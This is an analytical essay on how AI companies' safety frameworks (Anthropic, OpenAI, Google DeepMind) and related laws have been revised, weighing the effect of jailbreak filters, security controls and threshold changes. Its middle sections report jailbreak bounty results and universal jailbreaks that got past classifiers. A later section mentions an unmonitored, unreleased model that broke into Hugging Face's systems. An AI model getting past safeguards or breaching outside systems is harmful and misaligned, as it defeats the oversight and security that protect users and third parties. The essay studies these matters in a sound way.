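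The assessment must cover the next twelve months and list any breaches of the framework since the last assessment, with the reasons for them. If those breaches suggest more will follow, the developer must plan how to prevent them. Every update needs a changelog describing how and why the text changed, and the developer must give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. These provisions require developers to explain themselves to the regulator but not to the public.

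| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer may change | Anything, if the framework still covers the ten required topics | Anything, if the framework still covers the ten required topics | Anything, if the framework stays up to date and at least "state-of-the-art" |
| How often it must review | At least once a year | At least once a year | Every 12 months, or sooner on reasonable grounds |
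| What reasons it must give | A justification for each material change | A justification for each material change | How and why it changed the text, for every update |
| Who receives them | The public, within 30 days | The public, within 30 days | The AI Office, within five business days |

The EU requires a framework to be at least state of the art, a standard that can become stricter without anyone rewriting it. If other developers find a better test, a framework built around the old one may no longer qualify. The requirement also makes loosening a framework harder to defend, unless the whole industry loosens at once and regulators accept that as the new state of the art. A developer that finds a risk unacceptable must also add safeguards and assess the risk again, so it would have trouble justifying a framework with no binding conditions.

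The Code itself may also need updating. In a statement accompanying the final version on artificialintelligenceact.eu, supporters of the safety chapter asked the European Commission to present a mechanism for updates at the same time.

The California and New York laws differ in a small provision that matters a good deal for how leniently they can be read. Both require developers to send a state office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months by default or on another "reasonable schedule". In California the developer chooses that schedule and informs the office in writing, while in New York the office has to agree to it.

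## Whether flawed early commitments improved evaluations and safeguards

A badly written commitment can still lead a company to do useful work. Anthropic's old policy had ambiguous tests and some targets that nobody could reach, but while it was in force the company built much stronger filters against biological and chemical misuse. Defenders of revision can argue that a rough first version was worth publishing and fixing later, while opponents can argue that the filters exist because Anthropic had promised not to release a dangerous model without them. Deciding between them requires knowing how well the filters work and how much the threat of delay contributed to building them.

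### The filters Anthropic built

Anthropic's filters, called Constitutional Classifiers, are language models that monitor a conversation as it happens and cut off an answer that looks dangerous. The "constitution" is a plain-English list of what users may and may not get help with. Researchers use it to generate training examples, so they can cover a new danger by changing the list.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Constitutional Classifiers* that they did the work as part of Anthropic's commitments under its Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky says researchers prioritised it largely because the policy had created pressure to resist jailbreaks. The Responsible Scaling Officer met regularly with people from the many departments involved and took part in decisions that could affect the goal.

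The first version was hard to get past. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that works on nearly all the dangerous questions in a field. About 183 people actively took part and spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more. To succeed, they had to get answers to ten test questions with at least half the detail an unfiltered model would give. None of the 113 reports they submitted met this standard. But this version was unusable because it blocked about 44% of ordinary traffic.

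The researchers then built a version that used less compute and raised far fewer false alarms. It blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test about chemical weapons, compared with 14% for the model alone. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points. It added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. However, the researchers did not pay people to attack this version, and human attackers can adapt, unlike a fixed set of attempts. It also covered only chemical weapons. When the researchers extended the method to the wider range of weapons in the first test, it refused about 1.74% of traffic.

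Anthropic deployed filters of this kind with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), they covered only biological weapons at first. The company wanted to stop people from getting extended help with a long project, rather than block single facts that are easy to find elsewhere. It expected people to find new jailbreaks and planned to fix them within days or weeks. In a separate safeguards report, Anthropic described supporting measures, such as more powerful filters that check conversations afterwards and exemptions for users whom staff have vetted.

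Karnofsky, who worked on the safeguards report, found that writing it helped Anthropic see its biggest remaining weaknesses. Anthropic now describes the report as an early form of the risk reports it promises to publish every three to six months. This is a fairly clear example of a company trying a practice under a rough policy, finding it useful and making it a regular duty in the next version.

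*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of the earlier filters and three successors. People tried to get each system to answer eight dangerous questions. The researchers counted a weakness as high-risk if it produced answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unfiltered model's answers.

| System | High-risk weaknesses found | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost, relative to the earlier filters |
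|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier filters | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% | 100% |
| One filter that reads question and answer together | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two-stage filter | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Final system | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The cost of the filters fell sharply. If the earlier filters added about as much to the cost of running the model as those in the 2025 paper, the final system adds less than 1%. It is less certain that the filters became stronger. If high-risk weaknesses were as common as in the earlier filters, testers would find between three and four on average in 198,000 attempts, but would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Refusals fell only slightly in these tests because most of the reduction since the 2025 paper had already happened.

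The tests also showed that the earlier filters were weaker than the 2025 results suggested. Testers used four of the weaknesses to get answers to all eight questions at half the detail, after an average of 27 hours' work. Nobody in the paid programme managed this against the two-stage filter, but outside experts did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

The 2023 version of Anthropic's policy might not have allowed the company to rely on those earlier filters, because it required that expert testers still fail after dozens of hours of trying. By May 2025, the policy required that realistic attackers be highly unlikely to get such help consistently, and that the company fix new jailbreaks promptly. The newer wording fits the way filters fail, since people eventually get past all of them, but it was also easier to meet.

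### Whether the filters would stop a serious attacker

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, doubts that the filters matter much. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he estimates that someone can jailbreak essentially any model with about ten hours of effort. Ten hours is a tiny part of the work of building a biological weapon, so he finds it strange to list the filters among the policy's successes. He adds that he has spent only about five hours thinking about the question and might be wrong.

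His example turned out to involve a chemical weapon, which the filters did not cover at the time. But one of the people behind the example replied that they had later got past the biological filters too, using a general method that took about 40 person-hours. They reported the weakness, and Anthropic patched it.

Habryka's point holds even on Cunningham and colleagues' figures. The one high-risk weakness in the final system took 30 hours to find, which would hardly delay a project lasting months. A better defence of the filters is that attackers reveal themselves while looking for a way past. Testers made about 198,000 attempts on that system, and even a small fraction of that number would give the company many chances to notice an attacker. Another commenter makes a similar argument about monitoring. This defence depends on the company watching closely and acting quickly, so the filters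 are only part of the protection.

Sharma and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a simple model in which a project needs many steps and an attacker has a 60% chance of getting detailed help with each. They chose 60% because their most successful tester got detailed answers to six of the ten questions. The chance of getting detailed help with all the steps in a ten-step project is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. But this assumes that the steps are independent and that attackers don't share what they find. In the test, four reports got half the detail on even the most resistant question, so a group that pooled its methods might have gotten that much on all ten. However, the researchers thought many high-scoring answers were less useful than their scores implied.

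The filters probably work better against novices, who were the main concern of the ASL-3 standard. A novice is less likely to find a jailbreak and less able to tell whether the model's answer is correct. Anthropic can therefore fairly claim progress on the problem it set out to solve, though Habryka may be right about attackers with more skill and money. Either kind of attacker could also use another company's model if its protections are weaker.

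### Mixed results in security

Anthropic reported more than 100 new security controls when it activated ASL-3. It said many followed best practices at other security-conscious organisations, so it might well have adopted them as it grew, even without the policy.

Egress bandwidth controls, a more unusual safeguard, limit how fast data can leave the computers that hold a model's weights. They rely on the weights being very large. If the weights took up 1,000 gigabytes and the system let out only 10 gigabytes a day, a thief who had already broken in would need 100 days to copy everything. During that time, staff could notice the unusual traffic and cut it off.

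These controls were still preliminary in May 2025. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until it would be very difficult to steal the weights unnoticed. The controls had already improved its ability to detect attacks, because staff had to work out how data was leaving its systems. They owe more to the policy than any other security measure does, but their value is hard to judge. Karnofsky considers them a pretty good bet, though he sees room for debate.

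Karnofsky credits the policy with more aggressive hiring in security, but the published figures don't clearly show it. In its ASL-3 standard, Anthropic expected 5% to 10% of employees to work on security. It reported 5.2% in May 2025, barely within that range, compared with about 8% a year earlier. The company was growing, so the security team may have grown while its share of the staff fell, and the two figures may not count the same jobs.

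### What spread beyond Anthropic

Anthropic says its policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to publish their own frameworks. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, which is critical of the company, also says that other leading companies "followed suit". But the order of events is weak evidence that Anthropic's policy led to the others. METR was hoping to persuade several developers to adopt such policies, and companies had already written up their safety practices for the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, so OpenAI and Google DeepMind might have published something similar without Anthropic's example.

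Anthropic says that some other companies have adopted filters for biological weapons like its own. But when Cunningham and colleagues published Anthropic's two-stage filter, they cited one that OpenAI had already described in 2025, so Anthropic wasn't always first.

The frameworks' effect on evaluations is easier to explain, though still hard to prove. A company that defines a threshold by how much a model helps a novice needs to measure that help. In 2023, OpenAI had only outlined a trial to do this. By 2026, researchers had tested novices in a laboratory. The results were ambiguous, but they are much better evidence than a quick test of a model's textbook knowledge.

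Companies have also published more about the risks of their models. Karnofsky says that as models improved on tests of dangerous capabilities, companies acknowledged greater risk and spent more on safeguards, rather than merely writing harder tests. The precautions Anthropic and OpenAI took in 2025 fit this description. Publishing this information makes mistakes easier to find. METR could object to the staff survey behind Anthropic's February 2026 risk report because the company had published its reasoning. METR is a useful outside check on such reports, but it is less independent when judging whether frameworks were a good idea, since it helped devise them.

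Lawmakers have mostly copied the less demanding part of these policies. Anthropic points to rules in California, New York and the EU that require developers to publish frameworks. Karnofsky agrees that requiring such a policy is a substantial part of many promising laws, but says that none has come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause. He thinks it is much easier, in the current political environment, to require what developers already do. That is a good argument for publishing a rough policy early. But the laws so far also suggest that a company's promise to pause isn't enough to make pausing a legal requirement.

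Habryka thinks the wider field of AI safety gave up too much for these gains. He says it put most of its resources into if-then commitments and the tests they relied on, instead of persuading governments to slow AI development directly. He now considers those commitments dead. No one can know what the other strategy would have achieved, but any estimate of the frameworks' benefit should account for the time and talent that went into them.

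### What Anthropic would have done without its policy

No one can observe what Anthropic would have done without its policy. The company had other reasons to build filters, including its reputation, possible lawsuits and staff concerns. Karnofsky points out that blocking these jailbreaks was an odd goal for a business, and he has a strong impression that the policy is why it received such priority. He was close to the work, so his impression carries some weight, but he also helped invent this kind of policy.

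In 2025, Anthropic built its strongest filters for the dangers covered by the ASL-3 standard and left most other misuse to weaker protections. A general worry about jailbreaks would more likely have led to moderate protection across many topics, which Karnofsky thinks might have been better. The narrow focus therefore gives some support to his view that the policy shaped the work. However, Anthropic also considered biological weapons unusually dangerous, so it might have started there without the policy.

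Even if the policy led to the filters, the people who worked on them might have done something more valuable instead. Karnofsky concedes that even for the researchers who developed the classifiers, it isn't obvious that the project was a better use of their time than the alternatives. He defends it mainly because it was relatively quick and produced something useful. The work of running the filters, handling complaints and deciding on exemptions went on much longer, and nobody has published an estimate of how much time it took.

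### Delay and embarrassment

Anthropic's new policy relies mainly on public goals, without a general promise to stop if the company misses them. This works only if embarrassment is a strong enough incentive, as Karnofsky thinks it mostly was under the old policy. He accepts that annoyed leaders and worse performance reviews are a weaker incentive than the prospect of having to stop training new models. He says it is "very much an open question" whether the new roadmap will motivate people as well, though he expects more specific and realistic goals to help.

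Anthropic's experience partly supports him. The old policy attached a threat of delay to the ASL-3 filters, ASL-3 security and the ASL-4 safeguards, but the outcomes were very different. The company steadily improved its filters, narrowed the security standard and struggled to make any useful plan for ASL-4. So the threat of delay wasn't enough by itself. The filters were also much easier for outsiders to test than the security measures. Users can look for a jailbreak and publicise it, but very few people can check how easily someone could steal the weights. If embarrassment was a powerful incentive, it should have worked best where failures were visible.

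All three goals involved both embarrassment and the threat, so none of this shows that embarrassment alone would have been enough. If the filters had not been ready in May 2025, Anthropic would have had to hold back Claude Opus 4 or find better evidence that the model didn't need them. This gave product teams a commercial reason to help, whatever they thought about biological weapons. It may also explain some of the later fall in the filters' cost, since a company that needs filters to release its best model has a strong reason to make them cheaper.

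The two incentives are also hard to separate because the embarrassment partly depended on the threat. Habryka says Anthropic employees told him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company to the mast. If he is right, many of the people who worked towards ASL-3 believed that Anthropic really would stop if it fell short. Missing a target is more embarrassing when the company has called it a condition of safe development than when it has described it from the start as open to change. Karnofsky may therefore be right about what motivated his colleagues but wrong about how they will behave under the new policy.

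There is little evidence from the new policy so far. After dropping its general promise to pause, Anthropic tightened an unpopular safeguard. It set the filters for Claude Fable 5, which came out after the rewrite, with a wider safety margin than for previous models and accepted more false refusals. But the model was also more capable than its predecessors, and new laws had given the company other reasons to be careful.

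In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its filters. The filters had been running only since May 2025, so the gap must have opened under the old policy and continued under the new one. This is a problem for both approaches, because staff can't fix a fault they haven't noticed, whether they are motivated by the threat of delay or by fear of embarrassment.

The roadmap will test Karnofsky's view better. One of its goals is to develop a way of attacking Anthropic's own systems that finds more than the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme have found combined. Meeting that goal would be only limited evidence that public targets are enough, because the company chose goals that its staff thought were achievable and will grade its own progress. A goal that turned out to be far more expensive than expected would be a stronger test, because the new policy lets Anthropic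 change its goals, though the company says it will "strive to avoid" lowering its ambitions simply because it can't deliver.

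## Which way the revisions have gone

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind can change their frameworks more or less at will, and going by their published versions, they have done so twelve times since 2023. If the fifth premise is right, and revising a flawed commitment works better than enforcing it, most of these changes should have fixed a flaw. For example, a company might have moved a threshold closer to the danger or replaced a test that its models had outgrown.

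A revision is looser if it permits something the old text ruled out or requires less of the company, tighter if it does the opposite, and clarifying if it settles what an unclear passage meant. These labels describe the text rather than its effects. A revision that lengthens the interval between tests is looser, but it may allow better tests, and a company can apply a vague clause strictly.

### Anthropic's changes in 2024 and 2025

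In October 2024, after missing one deadline, Anthropic extended its testing interval from three months to six so that staff would not have to rush. Whether the longer interval is safer depends on how many dangerous models a rushed test would miss.

If a model becomes dangerous at a random moment between tests, the next test comes an average of 1.5 months later under the old three-month interval and three months later under the new six-month one. If careful six-monthly tests catch 90% of dangerous models, and each later test has the same chance of catching a model that was missed, Anthropic would take about 3.7 months on average to discover the danger. Rushed three-monthly tests would find it sooner if they caught more than about 58% of dangerous models. A test that lacks some elicitation techniques could plausibly fall below that level, but Anthropic's explanation included no estimate of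 how much worse the rushed tests were.

Version 2.1, in March 2025, mostly tightened the policy. Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction, and said such models would need more than ASL-3 safeguards. It also promised to reconsider its thresholds whenever it moved up to a new set of safeguards. In 2023 it had promised to define ASL-4 before it trained an ASL-3 model, and these changes partly supplied that definition.

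In the same version, Anthropic split its threshold for AI research into two levels. A model would reach the lower one by fully automating entry-level research work, and the upper one by dramatically accelerating the growth of effective compute. A split like this can weaken a framework as well as strengthen it, because a company can attach weaker safeguards to the lower level than the combined threshold required. Anthropic described all of this as minor clarification, and its summary cited no new evidence.

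Six weeks later, in version 2.2, Anthropic excluded all sophisticated insiders from the threats covered by the ASL-3 security standard, just as the standard came into use. The old text had named only one kind of excluded insider, and people usually take a list of exceptions to be complete, so the change is better described as a loosening than a clarification. Anthropic's short summary of the change again cites no new evidence, such as an estimate of what it would cost to stop a sophisticated insider.

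### What version 3.0 turned into advice

Version 3.0, of February 2026, was a much larger change. Anthropic separated what it would do regardless of what its competitors did from what it thought the whole industry should do. The central table in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) shows how much the two differ.

| Capability | What Anthropic plans to do itself | What it recommends for the industry |
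|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep its ASL-3 protections at least as strong as they are | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Helping well-resourced teams make new ones | Extend protections of that strength to more uses, and advise policymakers on specific threats | Protections that hold against well-resourced attackers, with security around RAND's Security Level 4 |
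| Automating or dramatically accelerating AI research | Research projects on security, central records of AI development, tests of the model's goals and of its filters, and externally reviewed risk reports | Security around Level 4, and protection against insiders with full access, up to the chief executive |

For known weapons, the two columns nearly match. Anthropic expects to keep meeting its own recommendation, and it promises to maintain measures at least as robust as its existing ones. Version 3.0 therefore still contains at least one binding commitment.

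The gap is much wider for automated research. Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met the new policy's threshold for this, which commits it to the measures in the middle column. People generally understood the old policy to require security against state-backed attackers at its upper research threshold, and a pause if that security was not ready. Anthropic defined the old threshold differently, so it is uncertain whether that threshold would have been met too. This is still the closest we have to a direct comparison of the two policies, and the new one requires much less.

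Although the rewrite loosened the consequences of a bad finding, it strengthened Anthropic's duty to disclose one. Anthropic must now publish regular Risk Reports on both the models it has released and those it uses only internally. In them it must explain whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks.

Anthropic had some new evidence for the rewrite, mainly its ambiguous laboratory trial and its difficulty in judging the research threshold. Its argument about competition was a forecast about a situation that Anthropic says "has not yet arisen".

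Anthropic was also not escaping a requirement at the last minute. Two weeks before publishing version 3.0, it had decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower research threshold. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to write a case about the risk that its models were pursuing the wrong goals. The company had already promised similar reports for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, so it was doing much of this work early. The requirements it thought it could not meet belonged to the higher levels, which its leaders thought might apply within two years.

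### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic published version 3.1 37 days later, after readers pointed out two unclear passages. The company clarified that it may pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate, even if the policy doesn't require it, and explained what it means by AI doubling the pace of progress.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) uses an example to explain what doubling the pace of progress means. If developers use three times as much computing power in a normal year, and better methods make that power go three times as far, effective compute grows ninefold. At double the pace, two such years of progress would fit into one, and effective compute would grow 81-fold (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity doesn't count, because it may not double progress.

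This definition is sensible, and choosing it made a large difference. If the threshold had been defined by productivity, Anthropic would have passed it by a wide margin, assuming its staff's later estimates of their own productivity were even roughly right. The insider footnote and this definition both resolved an ambiguity by choosing the reading that required less of the company. A clarification, even a correct one, can therefore matter as much as openly loosening a requirement.

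Version 3.2, in April 2026, is the best example of a revision fixing a flaw. Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of the Risk Reports and approve the reviewers, and it required regular briefings for the Trust. Critics had complained that the policy rarely required outside review, and Karnofsky had conceded the point. The company acted within about nine weeks, although the Trust still has to decide to use its new power. In March, Anthropic had also published a revised procedure that gives employees more ways to report possible breaches of the policy and to ask about them informally. That change makes the policy easier to enforce but doesn't alter any safeguard.

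In version 3.3, Anthropic redefined its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, saying that it wanted to track the threat better. The new threshold is easier to meet in one respect and harder in another. The weapon now only has to threaten damage comparable to COVID-19's, rather than far beyond it. But the model must do more. Before, it only had to "significantly help" a team with expert backing. Now it must be able to replace one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, so that a well-funded team could carry out the whole project without recruiting one.

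Anthropic also now uses a fixed baseline for comparison, which is what such a team could do with the best AI models of 2023. This is an improvement because if the company compared each model only with the one before, it could say every time that the new model added little, even as the total help became very large.

The threshold for AI research also changed between April and July 2026. Anthropic's summaries of versions 3.2 and 3.3 don't mention the change, so it probably came with version 3.4, which took effect on July 8. In version 3.1, Anthropic compared the pace of progress with what it would expect without significant help from AI. It now also compares it with the fastest sustained progress it has observed without such help, over at least three generations of models. If Anthropic would expect 10 points of progress a year but has seen 13 sustained, the threshold rises from 20 points to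 26. The trend must also seem "likely" to lead to even greater acceleration, where before it was enough that it "could".

A good argument for this change is that Anthropic can observe its past progress but can only guess what would have happened without AI. But the change also makes the threshold harder to reach, and the timing is awkward. METR found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15, a week after version 3.4 took effect. Anthropic announced in November that it had met the harder version, so the new wording may have delayed the announcement but didn't let the company avoid the threshold altogether.

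### What "living document" had led people to expect

Many critics of version 3.0 accept that the policy was always going to change. They expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, and were surprised when it removed the general if-then structure, which was why many of them had supported such policies. One critic said people had made career decisions because of the promise to pause.

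Anthropic employees had repeatedly told Habryka that the policy was binding, and he draws a similar distinction. He says they told him, at most, that Anthropic would revise the policy as it learned what made one effective. They didn't say it would keep the policy only if other companies adopted similar ones, and he argues that Anthropic could easily have written that condition into the text if that was the intention.

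Karnofsky answers that he never expected only the details to change. Other large projects he has worked on changed almost beyond recognition, and he thinks people should expect the same of a completely new way of managing risk. He suspects there is some truth in the complaints about broken promises, but says he has seen few specifics about who promised what. He also notes that his early writing on if-then commitments discussed escape clauses, including a suggested clause that would have let a company stop complying if a developer outside the arrangement was close to building more capable models.

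This supports Karnofsky's account of his own views, but people who relied on Anthropic's policy were relying on its text, which had a much narrower emergency clause than the one he suggested. Anthropic now says that the old policy committed it to reduce the risk from its models "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the commitment had always depended on what other developers did.

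Both sides agree that Anthropic had the power to make the change. They disagree about whether readers should have expected it, and the critics have the better case. In the 2023 policy, Anthropic warned that its tests and later safety levels were likely to change, but gave no such warning about the pause. Karnofsky may be right that first versions usually need fundamental changes, but readers couldn't have predicted from that which part Anthropic would drop.

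Anthropic could also have kept the old policy until it needed an exception. Karnofsky says this would not obviously have been the wrong decision, though he leans against it. Changing the policy early was more candid, since outsiders learned well in advance that the company did not intend to pause alone. But it has made the company's remaining promises less credible. Anthropic now says it will not weaken its protections against known weapons, and readers have to wonder whether this promise is firmer than the promise to pause was.

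### OpenAI's revisions

OpenAI has published one full revision, in April 2025, with changes in several directions. The company stopped tracking persuasion under the framework, a loosening that Fortune put in the headline of *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas of capability, down from four in the beta.

One of OpenAI's new criteria for tracking a risk is that it is measurable. This is odd in a document that OpenAI first justified by how little anyone knew, because the least understood risks are often the ones people can't yet measure. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI also created a second group, Research Categories, so it need not ignore everything it leaves off the main list.

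Other changes tightened the framework. OpenAI replaced the beta's nearly unreachable definition of Critical hacking ability, which made a real difference to its assessment of Astra sixteen months later. It also gave much more attention to the danger of a model misbehaving during internal use. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praises this change and describes the new structure as more sensible. But it criticizes the sections on safeguards for generally not specifying how confident OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, concluding that the framework therefore "isn't much of a commitment".

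OpenAI, by contrast, said it had set "stronger requirements" for what counts as sufficiently minimising a risk. The new wording could be stricter or more lenient than the beta's cruder limits on risk scores, depending on how the company applies it.

The clause on rivals is a clearer loosening, because it gives OpenAI a new way to relax its requirements. Besides the conditions described earlier, OpenAI promised to keep its safeguards at "a level more protective", according to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025), though the quoted sentence gives no baseline for comparison. The company added the clause three months before it first rated one of its systems High in biology.

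OpenAI and Anthropic now both make some safeguards depend on what competitors do, but with opposite defaults. OpenAI's requirements apply until it confirms that a rival's release has changed the risk. The commitments that Anthropic ties to competitors apply only if it can be confident that those competitors are taking the same precautions. Karnofsky says it is very hard to know the state of competitors' safeguards, and without that knowledge OpenAI remains bound by its full requirements, while Anthropic is bound only by its own, more modest plans.

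OpenAI announced a second revision in August 2026, after one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company thought its framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. It had not been monitoring the model responsible because it had underestimated the model's abilities. OpenAI now requires constant monitoring whenever it uses reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitoring is intended to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. It adds about 20% to the computing cost, so a company would be unlikely to adopt it just for appearances.

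OpenAI had apparently not published the new framework by early December 2026. Its safety news page, *Safety*, lists nine announcements between October 7 and November 9, none of which is a new version of the framework. When OpenAI rated Astra Critical on September 1, it still referred readers to the April 2025 version.

In the meantime, OpenAI has announced stricter practices in separate posts. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, argues that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and says it is working on a framework to codify the practices. Under *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, the company would contain models in isolated environments during research, test and closely monitor them in internal use, and protect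 against misuse and misbehaviour after release.

These posts point towards a tighter framework. But OpenAI can drop a practice described in a post more easily than a framework requirement, because it doesn't have to follow the framework's procedure for changes to do so. More than three months after announcing the rewrite, the company was still working under a text it had called out of date.

OpenAI has also suggested how such rules should change in future. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, its paper for policymakers, recommends agreeing on safeguards now and "strengthening rules as capabilities evolve". The rules would be a living document, but revisions would only make them stricter. A later proposal is more flexible. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI wants shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed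 human abilities. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing a limit, and the limits could change as confidence in safety techniques grew.

This is an if-then commitment for the whole industry, though OpenAI left open who would enforce it. The proposal would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. In 2023, Anthropic planned to use a similar measure to estimate effective compute. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that the figures are hard to compare between companies and miss the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Three years on, developers are still looking for a reliable way to decide when a model has reached a threshold.

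### Google DeepMind's revisions

Google DeepMind's revisions have mostly added to its framework. The main additions were recommended security levels in February 2025 and coverage of harmful manipulation that September. Version 3.1 (April 2026) has no clear direction, because the company left some safeguards to later judgement but also recommended strong security for automated AI research.

Counting only the direction of changes favors companies that started with vague policies, which makes the comparison unfair to Anthropic. Google DeepMind's record looks like the best of the three, but its first framework contained few firm promises, so almost any specific addition tightened it. Anthropic had promised much more in 2023 and therefore had much more to take back.

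### The record taken together

| Revision | Main change | Direction | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0, October 2024 | Testing interval from three months to six | Looser | After one missed deadline |
| Anthropic 2.1, March 2025 | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes | Tighter | Well before any model was known to reach it |
| Anthropic 2.2, May 2025 | More insiders excluded from ASL-3 security | Looser | The month the standard came into use |
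| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | Public goals in place of a general promise to pause | Looser | Up to two years before the higher levels might apply |
| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | Regular Risk Reports | Tighter | No deadline |
| Anthropic 3.1, April 2026 | Research threshold refers to progress, not productivity | Clarifying, towards the less demanding reading | Months before the threshold was met |
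| Anthropic 3.2, April 2026 | Trust can request outside reviews and approve reviewers | Tighter | After criticism |
| Anthropic 3.3, May 2026 | New definition of help with novel weapons | Mixed | Unclear |
| Anthropic, by July 2026 | Research threshold harder to reach | Looser | Months before the threshold was met |
| OpenAI 2, April 2025 | Persuasion no longer tracked | Looser | No known deadline |
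| OpenAI 2, April 2025 | Critical hacking threshold easier to reach | Tighter | Sixteen months before it applied |
| OpenAI 2, April 2025 | Clause on rivals' releases | Looser | Three months before the first High rating in biology |
| OpenAI, August 2026 (practice only) | Monitoring of training for the most capable models | Tighter | After the Hugging Face breach |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Security level for each threshold | Tighter | No known deadline |
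| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Harmful manipulation added | Tighter | No known deadline |
| Google DeepMind 3.1, April 2026 | Some safeguards left for later | Unclear | No known deadline |

Seven of these changes are tighter and six are looser, so companies have used revision to strengthen their commitments as well as to weaken them. But this count gives equal weight to every change, and the loss of Anthropic's general promise to pause matters more than several of the smaller improvements combined. Several entries also rely on the companies' own summaries, and a company has little reason to draw attention to a small loosening. Anthropic's harder research threshold, for example, is easiest to see by comparing the two texts.

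A company can also act more strictly than its policy requires. According to InfoCom, Anthropic delayed the main training of new frontier models by six weeks in 2026, after it had dropped its general promise to pause. It said this decision was unrelated to any safety incident. OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety, even though this put it at some competitive disadvantage and it didn't know whether other developers had comparable standards. A company with a loosened policy can therefore still be careful, but outsiders can't count on it.

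### After an incident and before a deadline

The timing of the changes is more revealing than their number. OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face breach with expensive new monitoring, but three of the looser changes (the insider footnote, the clause on rivals and the harder research threshold) came shortly before a requirement was likely to apply, or just as it did.

In 2024, Anthropic finished its tests after the deadline, and when nothing bad happened, it extended the deadline. OpenAI and Anthropic could both say that they had learned from experience, but OpenAI had learned from a breach that its safeguards were too weak, while Anthropic had learned that a rule was inconvenient and that breaking it slightly had caused no visible harm. Anthropic's kind of lesson is much less informative about rare disasters, as NASA's experience with the shuttle's seals shows.

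Companies may have an innocent reason for loosening a requirement just before it applies. People often find a requirement's faults only when they are about to work under it and study it closely. This could well have happened with the insider standard, which Anthropic's staff had understood in two different ways. But if close study were the whole explanation, companies should also sometimes discover at the last minute that a requirement is too weak, and none of the published versions contains a clear case of a company tightening a requirement just before it applied. The revisions are few and some are hard to classify, so this could be chance, but it is also what we would expect if the approaching burden of compliance influenced the decision.

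Revisions made after an incident are easier to trust, because outsiders can see what went wrong and the company usually takes on new burdens. But they come too late to prevent that incident. OpenAI left a capable model unmonitored because it had underestimated the model, and another company's systems were breached before OpenAI corrected the mistake.

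## The precautionary reply

Opponents of revision can agree that nobody in 2023 knew which thresholds would work, and argue that the drafters should therefore have set tighter commitments to leave room for error. If a company still doesn't know where danger begins three years later, it has learned nothing that would justify loosening those commitments. This is the hardest objection for defenders of living documents to answer, because it accepts their first premise.

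### Choosing a trigger without knowing where danger begins

Suppose a company has to decide in advance what level of capability will trigger its safeguards, without knowing the level at which models become dangerous. Suppose also that each point the trigger is set too high is nine times as bad as each point it is set too low.

The company can find the best trigger by asking whether to raise it by one more point. Let *p* be the probability that danger begins below the current trigger. Raising the trigger by a point then adds a loss of 9 with probability *p* and avoids a loss of 1 with probability 1 − *p*. The increase is worthwhile if 9*p* is less than 1 − *p*, or equivalently if *p* is below 10%. The best trigger is therefore the 10th percentile of the company's beliefs about where danger begins, the level at which it sees a 10% chance that danger has already begun.

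If those beliefs follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 100, the 10th percentile is 1.28 standard deviations below 100. The best trigger is then about 87 if the standard deviation is 10, and about 74 if it is 20. The company should act earlier when it is less sure, even though its best guess about where danger begins is the same in both cases.

| Cost of acting too late, relative to too early | Best trigger, standard deviation 10 | Best trigger, standard deviation 20 |
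|---|---|---|
| One ninth | 113 | 126 |
| Equal | 100 | 100 |
| 3 times | 93 | 87 |
| 9 times | 87 | 74 |
| 99 times | 77 | 53 |

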